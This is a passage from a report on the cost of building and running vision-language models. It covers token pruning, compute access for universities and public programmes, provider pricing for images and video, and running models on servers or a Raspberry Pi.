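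On two of the three tests, using the model's existing option to switch off long reasoning took less computation than taking notes, and it was at least as accurate on all three. The headline saving of 87 to 88% therefore depends on comparing LookAway with a model that reasons for thousands of tokens. Notes still saved computation in the trained models. The one that took notes needed 40 to 59% as much computation for decoding as the one trained with the video in view, with no significant difference in accuracy. Both trained models lost almost 3 points on hour-long videos, probably because their training clips lasted only two to three minutes.

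### Drawing numbers as a picture

A picture can also take fewer tokens than the text it replaces. Jalli and colleagues drew mobile-phone mast records as charts, which took 3.6 to 10.4 times fewer tokens than the numbers written as text. Each measurement took 15 to 20 tokens as text because the models split long decimals into many pieces.

Energy fell by less, a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, partly because writing the answer took the same work in both cases. The researchers had also cut the text short, so the models processed only about 1.9 to 6.2 times as many tokens with the numbers as with the chart.

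Savings were larger in a second test on single series from cloud-computing monitors, each with 1,243 to 4,730 measurements. Giving the models a chart used 4.5 to 18.3 times less energy than giving them the numbers. The models also detected faults better with the chart, scoring 0.70 to 0.88 on average, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 with the numbers.

The method suits long series of measurements in which the shape matters, such as a spike or a slow hump. The researchers removed the numbers and tick marks from the axes, so a model could see that traffic had collapsed but could not read its exact value. Fine detail hardly mattered, as a chart with 70% fewer visual tokens scored 0.354 on fault detection, compared with 0.347 for the sharper one. The method would not suit an invoice or a table of prices, because it would lose the exact figures.

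Processing a page as an image saves less for ordinary prose, because text tokens already represent it compactly. At about four characters per token, a page of 3,000 characters takes roughly 750 text tokens. The same A4 page scanned at 100 dots per inch, which is barely sharp enough to read, takes 25 × 36 = 900 visual tokens under Qwen3-VL's rule.

### From FLOPs to seconds and joules

Papers on discarding tokens usually emphasize the reduction in FLOPs, but running time falls by less. *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) and *Beyond Attention Scores* (2026) report both measures for VLMs. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports both for vision encoders alone, in batches of 64 images.

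| Test | Cut in FLOPs | Cut in time |
|---|---|---|
| *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models*, LLaVA-1.5 | 85% | 55% |
| *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models*, LLaVA-NeXT | 94% | 65% |
| *Beyond Attention Scores*, 576 tokens cut to 16 | 85% | nearly 50% |
| *Later Is Better*, larger encoder | 25% | 21% |

Removing visual tokens saves a smaller share of time than of FLOPs. The gap is smallest for the encoder alone, where a full batch keeps the chip busy with arithmetic. A whole VLM must still run the encoder up to the point where tokens are removed, and then decode, which needs few FLOPs but takes a lot of time. *Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove* (2026) found that going from full resolution to 304 visual tokens cut the average response time by 26%, from 482 to 356 milliseconds. Below about 160 tokens, removing more saved little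 time, because decoding and fixed overhead took up most of what remained.

The same method can help one model far more than another. *FP-Prune* (2026) made whole requests 2.4 to 3.4 times faster on LLaVA-NeXT, which starts with many visual tokens, but only 1.3 to 1.45 times faster on a Qwen model. Long answers can also shrink the savings. *HAP* (2026) reports that discarding 75% of the visual tokens saves LLaVA-1.5-7B only 6.9% of a request's FLOPs once the text reaches the model's limit of about 2,000 tokens. Larger batches can increase the benefit. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the method's speed-up grew from 1.9 times with one request to 2.4 times with eight.

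StateKV needs the attention scores, which the fastest attention software does not return. Eyzaguirre and colleagues therefore first ran it on slower software, where it beat ordinary attention only on sufficiently long videos. Replacement software written for the method let it beat ordinary attention on shorter videos too.

Few studies report energy savings in joules. In the chart experiment at Ericsson, cutting visual tokens by 70% saved 24% of the energy. A linear extrapolation suggests that removing the image entirely would have saved only about 35%, because the model still had to generate 256 tokens of output and the chips ran one request at a time. Measuring only time can understate the energy saved on a data-centre GPU, which can draw much more power in prefill than in decoding.

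### Whether cheaper processing leads to more use

If a method cuts the energy per request by 24%, a 32% rise in requests cancels the saving. None of these studies measured how users or companies respond to lower costs, but several of them use the savings for more computation.

Steunou and colleagues describe methods that discard tokens so that a model can read 10 to 20 times as many frames. One of them, EchoPrune, gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B 320 frames but kept only a tenth of their tokens, so the language model received about as many tokens as it normally does from 32 frames. Accuracy was 61.8% on Video-MME, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary model, and was the same on another test. But the encoder had to process ten times as many frames, so the request almost certainly used more energy than an ordinary one with 32 frames.

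Eyzaguirre and colleagues recommend using the computation StateKV saves to run a larger model. With StateKV, InternVL3-8B took about as many FLOPs to read a 512-frame video as the unmodified InternVL3-1B, and it scored 62.5% on Video-MME, compared with the smaller model's 46.2%. This is better for the user than running the small model with fewer FLOPs, but it leaves prefill FLOPs about the same and uses more energy for each word of the answer because the model is bigger.

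Lower costs can also make new uses practical. With 24 series per mast instead of eight, the Ericsson records exceed 128,000 tokens as text, more than many models accept, but still fit as charts. Jalli and colleagues estimate that charts save about 7.2 megajoules a day for 200 masts, but their figures for Llama-3.2-90B give that saving for a single round of checks. With a round every 15 minutes, charts would save about 190 kilowatt-hours a day. They would still use about 125 kilowatt-hours a day, which is new consumption for any operator that did not already run the checks with a language model.

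## Who can afford to build these models?

A university researcher can typically use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. With these, the researcher can adapt a finished VLM to a new task in an afternoon. Building an 8-billion-parameter VLM from an existing encoder and language model would take the same four GPUs about four months, and training a 32-billion-parameter language model from scratch would take them 28 years. Only a few companies and well-funded laboratories can do the largest jobs, and most other groups work with the models those organisations release.

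### Who trains large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of the computing gap between companies and universities. Among the quarter of 650 notable machine-learning models that used the most computing for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% of those from the early 2010s but only about 10% of those from the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers built 81%. Among models that learn from unlabelled data, the largest from an academically led team used less than 1% of the computing used for industry's largest, even though the team had time on supercomputers at a US national laboratory.

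The gap has not closed since. Companies built more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). Funding also varies widely among universities. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that annual research spending at the best-funded tenth of US computing departments with doctoral programmes recently rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the poorest quarter hardly changed.

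These counts cover the largest models, but most AI research doesn't involve building one. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They found 5,889 about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks (VLMs are one kind). They used a language model to extract the computing details from each paper and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

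Papers that used more computing power had higher acceptance rates and tended to collect more citations. But university and company groups used similar numbers of GPUs. The median paper used four, and only papers about pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, used significantly more.

The evidence linking GPU use to acceptance is weak. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes the papers it turns down, so the comparison included just 613 rejected or withdrawn papers. Those papers used fewer GPUs on average, but their distribution of GPU counts was very similar to that of accepted papers. Research groups with many GPUs also tend to have more staff and better reputations, which could explain both their GPU use and their acceptances.

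The similarity between universities and companies is also only limited reassurance, because just 13% of the papers concerned pre-training. The others mostly ran or adapted existing models, which takes a few GPUs at either a university or a company. A study of published papers also can't count the projects that groups never started because they lacked the chips. When Hao and colleagues measured the speed of the hardware instead of the number of GPUs, companies dominated the top of the range. Only 6% of the papers were about computer vision, while 86% were about language, so the study provides little evidence about VLMs in particular.

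Papers often understate the computing behind them. Only about one in six gave the number of GPUs used. In 140 cases, researchers could compare the paper's figure with the author's answer, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper listed. Some explained that they had left out experiments that weren't in the final version.

### What a university group has

An April 2024 survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what GPUs they could use for one project. The typical answer was also four GPUs, for days at a time, and the best-equipped researchers had 8 to 16 for days or four for weeks. Only 10% had access to the H100, then NVIDIA's newest data-centre chip. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting chips in the cloud, and 41% could not run one job across several machines. Allen and Taufer still cited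 the survey in November 2026.

The sample was small and the researchers recruited it through social media and academic chat groups, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language research. Among the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 36% used one or two, 52% used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. The median paper's hardware could do about 1,250 trillion FLOPs a second, the speed of four A100s, compared with 91 trillion in 2020. The growth came mainly from newer chips and from more papers using three to eight GPUs, not from a general move to very large clusters. Some of these papers have company authors, so university groups probably have less computing power.

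Whole universities own far more GPUs, but many people share them. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three. The University of Manchester has a one-sixth share of a regional system called Bede. Demand for Bede's newest nodes exceeds their capacity, while its nodes with V100s, a GPU two generations older than the H100, have time to spare, according to the university's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). A university's GPU count therefore overstates what a VLM project can use.

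At the other extreme, Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 1,100 GPUs. The university is considering spending roughly $25 million, or about $23,000 per GPU, on a second cluster of the same size, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). If the existing chips were as fast as H100s, the institute could train a 32-billion-parameter text model in about five weeks, but it would have to stop all its other work.

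Computing capacity is also growing more slowly at universities than at companies. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates growth of about 18% a year for university clusters, 43% for national systems and 78% for industrial ones. At those rates, a university cluster would slightly more than double in five years, while an industrial one would grow 18-fold.

Four GPUs can do more than many researchers assume. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training on common hardware and calculated how long full runs would take. With well-chosen software settings, a 325-million-parameter vision transformer, the type of encoder most VLMs use, would take 14 days on four A100s. A 1-billion-parameter text model would take 18 days, instead of 41 with default settings. But a 6.9-billion-parameter text model, about the size of the language model in a small VLM, would take 170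 days, far longer than most groups can keep four GPUs.

Buying chips is usually cheaper than renting them. In 2024, a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. The purchase price excludes electricity and staff, and buying only pays off if the machine stays busy. A group that needs 20 GPU-hours to adapt a VLM would pay about $37 at that rental rate, so even the 85% with no cloud budget could afford the job if their university allowed the expense.

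### Building on released models

Groups with few GPUs can do VLM research by downloading parts that others have trained. They can put a new connector between a released encoder and a released language model, or train an adapter on a finished VLM. The pattern is older than VLMs. Google released the text model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2019 and 65 in 2021.

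Between 2022 and 2024, foundation-model papers used Meta's Llama models more than any others. In VLM research, Chinese models now fill much of that role. Most of the energy measurements on open VLMs covered Alibaba's Qwen models, and many covered InternVL, from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *InternVL3.5* and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* both started from Qwen3 language models, and *GroundAnything* used the encoder from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The strongest open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also Chinese. Besiroglu and colleagues had already noted that Chinese research organisations, with government support, built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry.

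The organisations that release these parts make choices that later users can't easily undo. Anyone who builds on Gemma 3, for example, inherits its limit of 256 tokens per image and has to cut a page into pieces to read small text. The company also chooses the training pictures, the languages and the licence. Most companies keep their training data private, so a group that finds a flaw in an encoder often can't trace its cause. Retraining the encoder to fix it could take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

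Some design trends could make borrowing harder. A developer who trains the encoder and the language model together, as Moonshot did for K3, can still release the encoder separately. But if a model has no encoder, a group that wants to study how it processes images would have to work with the whole language model, and the largest of these are far too big for a university's machines.

The supply of chips also depends on trade policy, because Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American ones. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was trained on A800s, which NVIDIA designed to satisfy US export rules. Chinese laboratories had been renting NVIDIA chips abroad that they could not import. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim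 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

It is too early to measure the rule's effect on open-weight models. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Groups that have downloaded Kimi's parameters can keep using them, but they would wait longer for a better encoder.

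### What public computing programmes offer

Several governments provide computing time to researchers who can't afford it. The UK publishes the size of its allocations, so they can be compared with training costs. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Running nonstop, those chips would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year.

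Researchers new to AI supercomputers can apply for the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. That equals about five GPUs running continuously, little more than the typical academic already has. However, the chips are faster, and the researcher doesn't have to queue behind colleagues at the same university. A larger route, which closed to applications in July 2026, offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, according to the UK government's *AI open access call*.

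The table compares these routes with the cost of some training jobs. Khandelwal and colleagues found that H100s took about half as long as the same number of A100s. Isambard-AI's GH200s belong to the same generation as the H100, so the last column assumes that jobs timed on A100s or A800s need half as many GPU-hours there.

| Job | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs | UK route large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
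| Teach a VLM to decline some questions | 19 to 22 | 5 hours | Gateway |
| Tune LLaVA-1.5 | 68 (H100) | 17 hours | Gateway |
| Main training stage of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 11,400 (A800) | 4 months | Gateway |
| One run of Meta's DINOv3 encoder | 61,440 (H100) | 1.8 years | Open access |
| One run of the MetaCLIP ViT-G encoder | 368,640 (A100) | 10.5 years | Open access |
| First phase of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 | 977,000 (H100) | 28 years | Open access |
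| The whole DINOv3 project | about 9 million (H100) | 257 years | None |

An ordinary UK allocation therefore covers any adaptation, and it covers building a VLM from ready-made parts if the first attempt works. The largest allocations would cover one training run of a large encoder, or even of a mid-sized language model, but not the failed and exploratory runs that come before it. The DINOv3 project used more GPU-hours than the 8 million that the open access call had for all its projects combined.

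The budget of 8 million GPU-hours would cover 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Academics leading a project had to be lecturers or above, so a doctoral student could not apply alone. The call gave priority to fields such as materials science, fusion and medical research, although new algorithms for scientific discovery also qualified. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and the programme chose partly at random from those that scored well. The assessors also looked for previous use of GPUs, which favours groups that already have some.

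The programme has supported 414 projects at 43 universities, according to an official evaluation summarised in Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026). Capacity met demand during the period evaluated, but demand now seems to be reaching the machines' limits. One cause is a separate offer of computing time to start-ups, which drew more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in its first three months, according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), an announcement from Sovereign AI, the government fund that runs the offer. That is about 17 months of Isambard-AI's entire output, although applicants may ask for more than they need.

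Public machines also fall behind quickly. Salmon notes that between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn, the programme's Cambridge machine, fell from 92nd to 117th. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the programme 20 times larger by 2030.

The main US programme for AI, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), has supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years as a pilot. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The award is not much more than Harvard may spend on one cluster. It pays for coordinating access to computers, data and models rather than for a large new machine.

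On other US national systems, researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023, Allen and Taufer report. ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on those systems, approves small requests quickly and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Large requests go through competitive review, and most of the computing time goes to universities that already have the staff to win and use large allocations. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027.

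The European Union also provides public computing for AI through its EuroHPC supercomputers, and India does so through its IndiaAI Mission. Companies offer smaller amounts. Google gives up to $5,000 in cloud credits to academic staff and $1,000 to doctoral students, according to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*. At Amazon's 2024 price for reserved A100s, $5,000 would buy about 2,700 GPU-hours, enough for more than 100 small adaptation jobs or a quarter of the main training stage of an 8-billion-parameter VLM.

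### Does exclusion from large training runs harm research?

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that when universities can't afford enough computing, they lose the ability to test and criticise influential models. Company researchers have less reason to publish a product's weaknesses, and they share less of their work. In a sample of 94 conference papers that introduced new models, about 81% of the all-university teams released their code. The estimated rate for all-company teams was about 32 percentage points lower. Across the 25 largest areas of machine learning, university-only teams also lost the most ground in areas where abstracts mentioned large-scale computing more often. That correlation doesn't show that the cost of computing drove universities out, since companies may have hired the people who worked on those topics.

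Researchers at first credited the success of OpenAI's CLIP image encoder mainly to its training method, which matches pictures with captions. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that the method deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues blame the delay partly on the cost of pre-training, which kept smaller groups from running such comparisons. In the meantime, researchers may have neglected alternatives, such as training the encoder to help write the captions.

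Other evidence suggests that computing is not the most pressing problem for many researchers. *Resource Democratization* reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who worried more about finding talented people and good data than about computing. University and company researchers differed little. Related findings from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, show that most academics did not name computing as a major reason to leave for industry. Many would welcome computing from the government, but more chose grant money. Those who already used a lot of computing worried about it most, and for a minority it is the main obstacle. Both publications predate today's VLMs.

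An earlier survey of natural language processing researchers had different results. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 57% of respondents had been unable to run some experiments for lack of computing, and 36% reported no shortage. Fifteen people, less than 7% of the sample, had access to about 86% of all the GPUs. But researchers at small companies, who were among those with the fewest GPUs, reported the least trouble, so whether someone feels a shortage seems to depend on what they are trying to do.

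Influence is also spread more widely than hardware. Among the language papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the 20% with the most GPU capacity had 84 to 90% of the reported capacity between 2020 and 2023, but only 27 to 32% of the citations. After accounting for a paper's topic, year and conference, a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points on a 100-point citation ranking. A group can therefore do influential work with a few GPUs. But citations don't measure the effect of experiments that nobody ran, so this finding does not address the point about CLIP.

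Being unable to afford to build these models limits research on some questions more than others. Researchers with one gaming laptop or one Raspberry Pi showed how the energy of a request divides between processing an image and generating the answer. Methods for discarding visual tokens and for adapting models also need little hardware. But to learn how training an encoder alongside the language model affects the result, a group has to train both several times, changing one thing each time. The large developers rarely publish such comparisons, and the results in *InternVL3.5* do not isolate the effect of mixing text and images.

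Shortages of data and staff limit even well-equipped groups. Clark and colleagues had enough GPUs to train a family of VLMs but were short of open training data for long videos. Large training runs also need engineers who can keep hundreds of GPUs working together, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that doctoral students, who often work alone or in small teams, seldom have that help. The UK programme provides GPU-hours but does not pay salaries. Allen and Taufer add that applying for resources takes time, which is scarcest for academics with heavy teaching loads and little administrative support.

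More GPUs would also do little for researchers who want to examine a closed model, because they can't see its parameters or training data. For this problem, Besiroglu and colleagues recommend independent audits and special research access, in which a company lets outsiders study a model under agreed limits without handing over its parameters.

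## Who can afford to run these models?

A small organisation with an internet connection can have a commercial VLM process thousands of pages and a hundred hours of video a month for roughly $100 to $250. Running an open-weight model on its own server often costs more, because the server costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. A cheap board such as the Raspberry Pi draws only a few watts and needs no connection, but the small model it can hold answered 60% of simple questions correctly in one test.

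### How providers count images and video

Commercial providers charge more per output token than per input token, and each has its own rule for turning an image into tokens.

Claude models use one token for every 28-by-28-pixel square of an image, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. Claude 4.7 and later models shrink any image that would exceed 4,784 tokens. The limit for other models, such as the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, is 1,568 tokens.

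OpenAI calculates the tokens it bills for an image by counting the 32-pixel squares that cover it and multiplying by 1.2. Customers can choose a level of detail, and the "high" level allows at most 2,500 squares, or 3,000 tokens. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps the image at its original size, so a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes 14,100 tokens and costs almost five times as much as it would at "high".

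Google gives each image, PDF page or video frame a token budget that doesn't depend on its size. According to its *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 1,120 tokens for an image by default, 560 for a PDF page and 70 for a video frame, plus 25 for each second of sound.

Google accepts video files, while Anthropic and OpenAI accept only still images, so their customers have to cut a video into frames. Anthropic allows up to 600 images in a request (100 for models with shorter context lengths) and OpenAI up to 1,500. The table applies the three companies' rules to the same material. The scanned page is A4 at 150 dots per inch. The video has one frame a second, and the customer shrinks each frame to 512 by 288 pixels for Anthropic and OpenAI.

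| Provider | Phone photograph | Scanned page | One hour of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recent models | up to 4,784 | 2,835 | 752,000 |
| OpenAI, default setting | 14,100 | 2,574 | 623,000 |
| Google, default setting | 1,120 | 560 | 342,000, including sound |

Google's total for video rises to about 1.1 million tokens an hour at the "high" setting, which uses 280 tokens per frame. Rauf, Hasssan and Slabaugh (2026), in *HPP*, give a similar figure, 1.08 million, for an hour of video in Gemini.

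Prices per token are hard to compare because the providers' tokens cover different areas. The price of reading a thousand images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a better guide:

- $1.30 with Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens;
- $1.68 with a fast Gemini 3 model that Google lists at $1.50;
- $2.46 with GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs $2 according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*;
- $5.18 with Claude Opus 5.5, at $4;
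- $9.83 with GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8.

The two OpenAI figures assume that GPT-6.2 models count images as GPT-6 Astra does.

### A monthly bill

Suppose an organisation reads 10,000 scanned pages and 100 hours of video a month. It wants the full text of each page, about 750 tokens, and 3,000 tokens of notes on each hour of video. The table shows the cost of this work on GPT-6.2 Sol, the fast Gemini model and Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model that a hosting company runs for its customers. Gemma uses only 256 tokens per image, so the organisation cuts each page into four pieces to keep the letters legible.

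| | GPT-6.2 Sol | Fast Gemini 3 model | Gemma 3 4B, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $2 and $10 | $1.50 and $7.50 | $0.04 and $0.08 |
| Reading the pages | $51.48 | $8.40 | $0.41 |
| Writing out their text | $75.00 | $56.25 | $0.60 |
| Reading the video | $124.56 | $51.30 | $3.69 |
| Writing notes on the video | $3.00 | $2.25 | $0.02 |
| Total | $254.04 | $118.20 | $4.72 |

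On all three models, the output for the pages costs more than the input. The Sol bill would fall by at least $70 if the organisation wanted only the total from each invoice, in 50 tokens or fewer. Reasoning would add to the cost, because providers charge for reasoning tokens as output. Qwen3.6-27B wrote about 3,000 reasoning tokens for each video question in Li and colleagues' tests. At 3,000 per page, reasoning would add $300 on Sol and $225 on Gemini.

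Almost all of the cost for the video comes from reading it. Sampling one frame every five seconds would cut Sol's reading cost from $125 to $25, but the model would be more likely to miss brief events. The Sol figure leaves out sound. OpenAI listed its transcription model at $0.0045 a minute in September 2026, so transcribing all 100 hours would add $27.

The choice of model affects the cost more than any of these settings. The same work would cost about $1,016 on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is four times as expensive per token as Sol. It would cost about $13 on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in September, if Luna counts images the same way.

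The hosted Gemma price of $4.72 is only a rough guide. It comes from LMMarketCap, a price-comparison site that also lists Google's average output price as more than $15,000 per million tokens, which can't be right. Gemma 3 4B is also far weaker than the other two models, and the organisation would need to test it on its own pages before relying on it.

OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6 Astra for work sent in batches, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same discount would cut the Sol bill to $127. The Gemini bill uses prices that apply from January 2027, but until 31 December 2026 Google charges half the January price for batch input on one of its Gemini models.

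Input to GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. An hour of video in one prompt would go well over that threshold, but three 20-minute pieces, at about 208,000 tokens each, would stay under it. Each piece would have 1,200 frames, which is also within OpenAI's limit of 1,500 images per request.

Customers who ask several questions about one recording can pay the provider to keep the video's processed tokens. With the Gemini model, reading an hour of video costs about 51 cents the first time. Each further question costs about 5 cents for the stored tokens, and Google charges 34 cents for every hour it keeps them.

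Google also offers an "agentic" mode, which loads only the parts of a video that the model needs. PPC Land reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached roughly 90% accuracy in this mode on a test with hour-long videos, for close to 10 cents a question. The mode saves the most when the answer is in a short passage. Summarizing the whole recording still requires loading most of it.

### Why small operators pay more on their own server

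An organisation can download an open-weight model and run it on a server it rents or buys. At Amazon's 2024 prices for reserved machines, an A100 cost about $1.85 an hour. At that rate, running one A100 all month (730 hours) would cost about $1,350, more than five times the Sol bill.

The server would be busy for roughly nine hours, a little over 1% of the month. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, an H200 took 176 seconds to encode an hour of video and fill the cache, so 100 hours of video would take about five hours. In Sun and colleagues' test, three L40S chips answered 20 image requests a second. At that rate per chip, one chip could answer 10,000 requests in 25 minutes. If transcribing a page takes ten times as long as their average request, the 10,000 requests would take about four hours.

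Split among 80 customers with the same workload, the $1,350 comes to about $17 each. A provider with many customers can therefore charge little and still cover its costs, while an organisation that rents a whole GPU for its own use pays the full $1,350.

An idle A100 still draws about 80 watts, which adds up to 58 kilowatt-hours over the 721 idle hours. The nine working hours at 400 watts would use less than 4 kilowatt-hours. The rest of the server also draws power when idle.

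Each request uses more energy when traffic is light, even while the server is working. If staff scan the 10,000 pages during a 176-hour working month, a new page arrives about once a minute. If each takes 20 seconds to process, the chip is usually handling one page or none, and a page uses several times as much energy as it would in a full batch.

If the work can wait, an organisation can fill its batches by collecting a month of pages, renting a GPU for one night and processing them together. Nine hours would cost about $17 at the reserved price, and more without a long contract. That is far less than either commercial bill, although someone has to set up the software and check that it works. Providers also offer batch discounts to customers who can wait. For work that needs an answer within seconds, such as a help desk, the organisation has to keep a server running or pay a provider.

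### How long videos set a minimum price

A GPU can handle a request only if the model's parameters and the KV cache both fit in its memory. Long videos make the cache larger, so a buyer may need a GPU with more memory even to process one video a day.

The table adds the two amounts for one request at a time, with parameters stored at two bytes each.

| Model and video | Parameters | Cache | Total | Smallest common data-centre GPU |
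|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one hour at a frame every 2 seconds | 14 GB | 10 to 13 GB | 24 to 27 GB | L40S (48 GB) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one hour, at most 768 small frames | 54 GB | 5.5 GB | 60 GB | H100 (80 GB) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, same frames | 64 GB | 22 GB | 86 GB | H200 (141 GB) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 38 minutes at full 720p | 54 GB | 66 GB | 120 GB | H200 (141 GB) |

The last row shows the most video that model can take at one frame a second, given its limit of about a million tokens. The totals leave out the vision encoder's working memory, and some software needs far more memory.

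Because of these thresholds, the price rises in steps. Harvard's planned cluster works out at about $23,000 per GPU, so an owner who needs one data-centre chip spends roughly that much before the model answers its first question. Processing two videos at once may require a second chip.

Quantization can reduce the memory needed. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, and the capped hour of video brings the total to 19 gigabytes. That might just fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, which costs much less than a data-centre GPU. The percentage saving shrinks as the video gets longer, because quantizing the parameters doesn't make the cache smaller.

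Rauf and colleagues avoid the large cache. In their system, a large language model writes code that searches the video, and a small VLM processes only the frames or short clips that the code selects. Tested alone on LongVideoBench, a Qwen VLM with 2 billion parameters scored 57.4% and a VLM with 38 billion parameters scored 65.7%. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 68.3% when Kimi K2.6 wrote the search code and 76.3% when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it.

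Much of the gain depends on the large model. The small VLM reached only 59.2% when paired with MiniMax-M2.5, a weaker programmer. An organisation could run the small VLM on modest hardware and pay a provider for the large model, which would work mainly with text, but it would still need an internet connection and a budget for tokens.

### What a Raspberry Pi can do

Liao and colleagues ran Qwen2-VL-2B on the Raspberry Pi with the Hailo add-on chip. An average request, with one image and an answer of about 120 tokens, took 9.7 seconds and used 64 joules.

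Without the add-on, the Pi took 23 seconds and used 212 joules. After 14 to 17 minutes of continuous work, its ordinary processor slowed down to stay below its temperature limit, and the Pi ended up writing about 24% more slowly than at the start. With the add-on, the board stayed about 30 degrees cooler and kept its speed, and more than 80% of the processor was free for other programs.

The graded questions covered details such as the number of objects, their colours, the text on a sign, the cheapest item or a mistake in a calculation. The model got 15 of 25 right (60%), and the same model running on a Jetson Orin Nano Super got 16. With only 25 questions, one answer moves the score by 4 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be 15 or 20 points higher or lower.

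Misreading the images explains only part of the errors. When the researchers gave a text model of similar size a written description in place of each image, it still got 6 of 25 wrong.

Users can save energy by accepting lower accuracy. Limiting answers to 64 tokens instead of 256 cut accuracy on the Pi from 60% to 48%, but it also cut the energy used per correct answer from 92 joules to 74. Saving energy this way makes little sense if someone has to find and correct the mistakes. If 4,000 of the 10,000 pages contained an error and each took a minute to fix, the corrections would take 67 hours of staff time. At any wage above about $4 an hour, that would cost more than having GPT-6.2 Sol read all the pages, although Sol would make some mistakes too.

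The Pi could finish the whole monthly job. By the board's energy equation, transcribing a page in 750 tokens would take about 316 joules and 48 seconds, or five and a half days for all the pages. Describing each of the 360,000 video frames at low resolution in about 20 words would take about 17 joules and 2.6 seconds, or nearly 11 days for all the frames. The total would be about 16 days of nonstop work and 2.6 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 50 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. These estimates apply the equation beyond the answer lengths it was fitted to, and a list of separate frame descriptions is much less useful than notes on the video as a whole.

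A Raspberry Pi costs little to run, but it is rarely cheaper overall than a hosted model. A question about a one-megapixel image, with a 120-token answer, costs about 0.37 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol. Every $100 spent on the Pi would pay for about 27,000 such questions on Sol, or about 5 million on the hosted Gemma 3 4B. The Pi would have to run continuously for about a year and a half to answer 5 million. Its main advantages are that it works offline and keeps the images on site.

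### Running on a battery

A 50 watt-hour battery, about the size of a laptop's, holds 180,000 joules. At 64 joules per image question, the Pi could answer about 2,800 questions one after another on a single charge, which would take seven and a half hours.

The Pi draws about 4 watts even when idle, which drains the same battery in about 12 hours. With the VLM loaded, the idle draw is 4.6 watts and the battery lasts 11 hours.

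Idle power therefore determines how long the battery lasts in most real uses. If a health worker asks 100 questions a day, the board uses less than 2 watt-hours to answer them and about 95 while idle. If the worker switches the board on for only one hour a day and asks all 100 questions then, daily use falls to about 5 watt-hours, and the battery lasts almost ten days. Starting the board and loading the model would use some extra energy, which Liao and colleagues did not measure.

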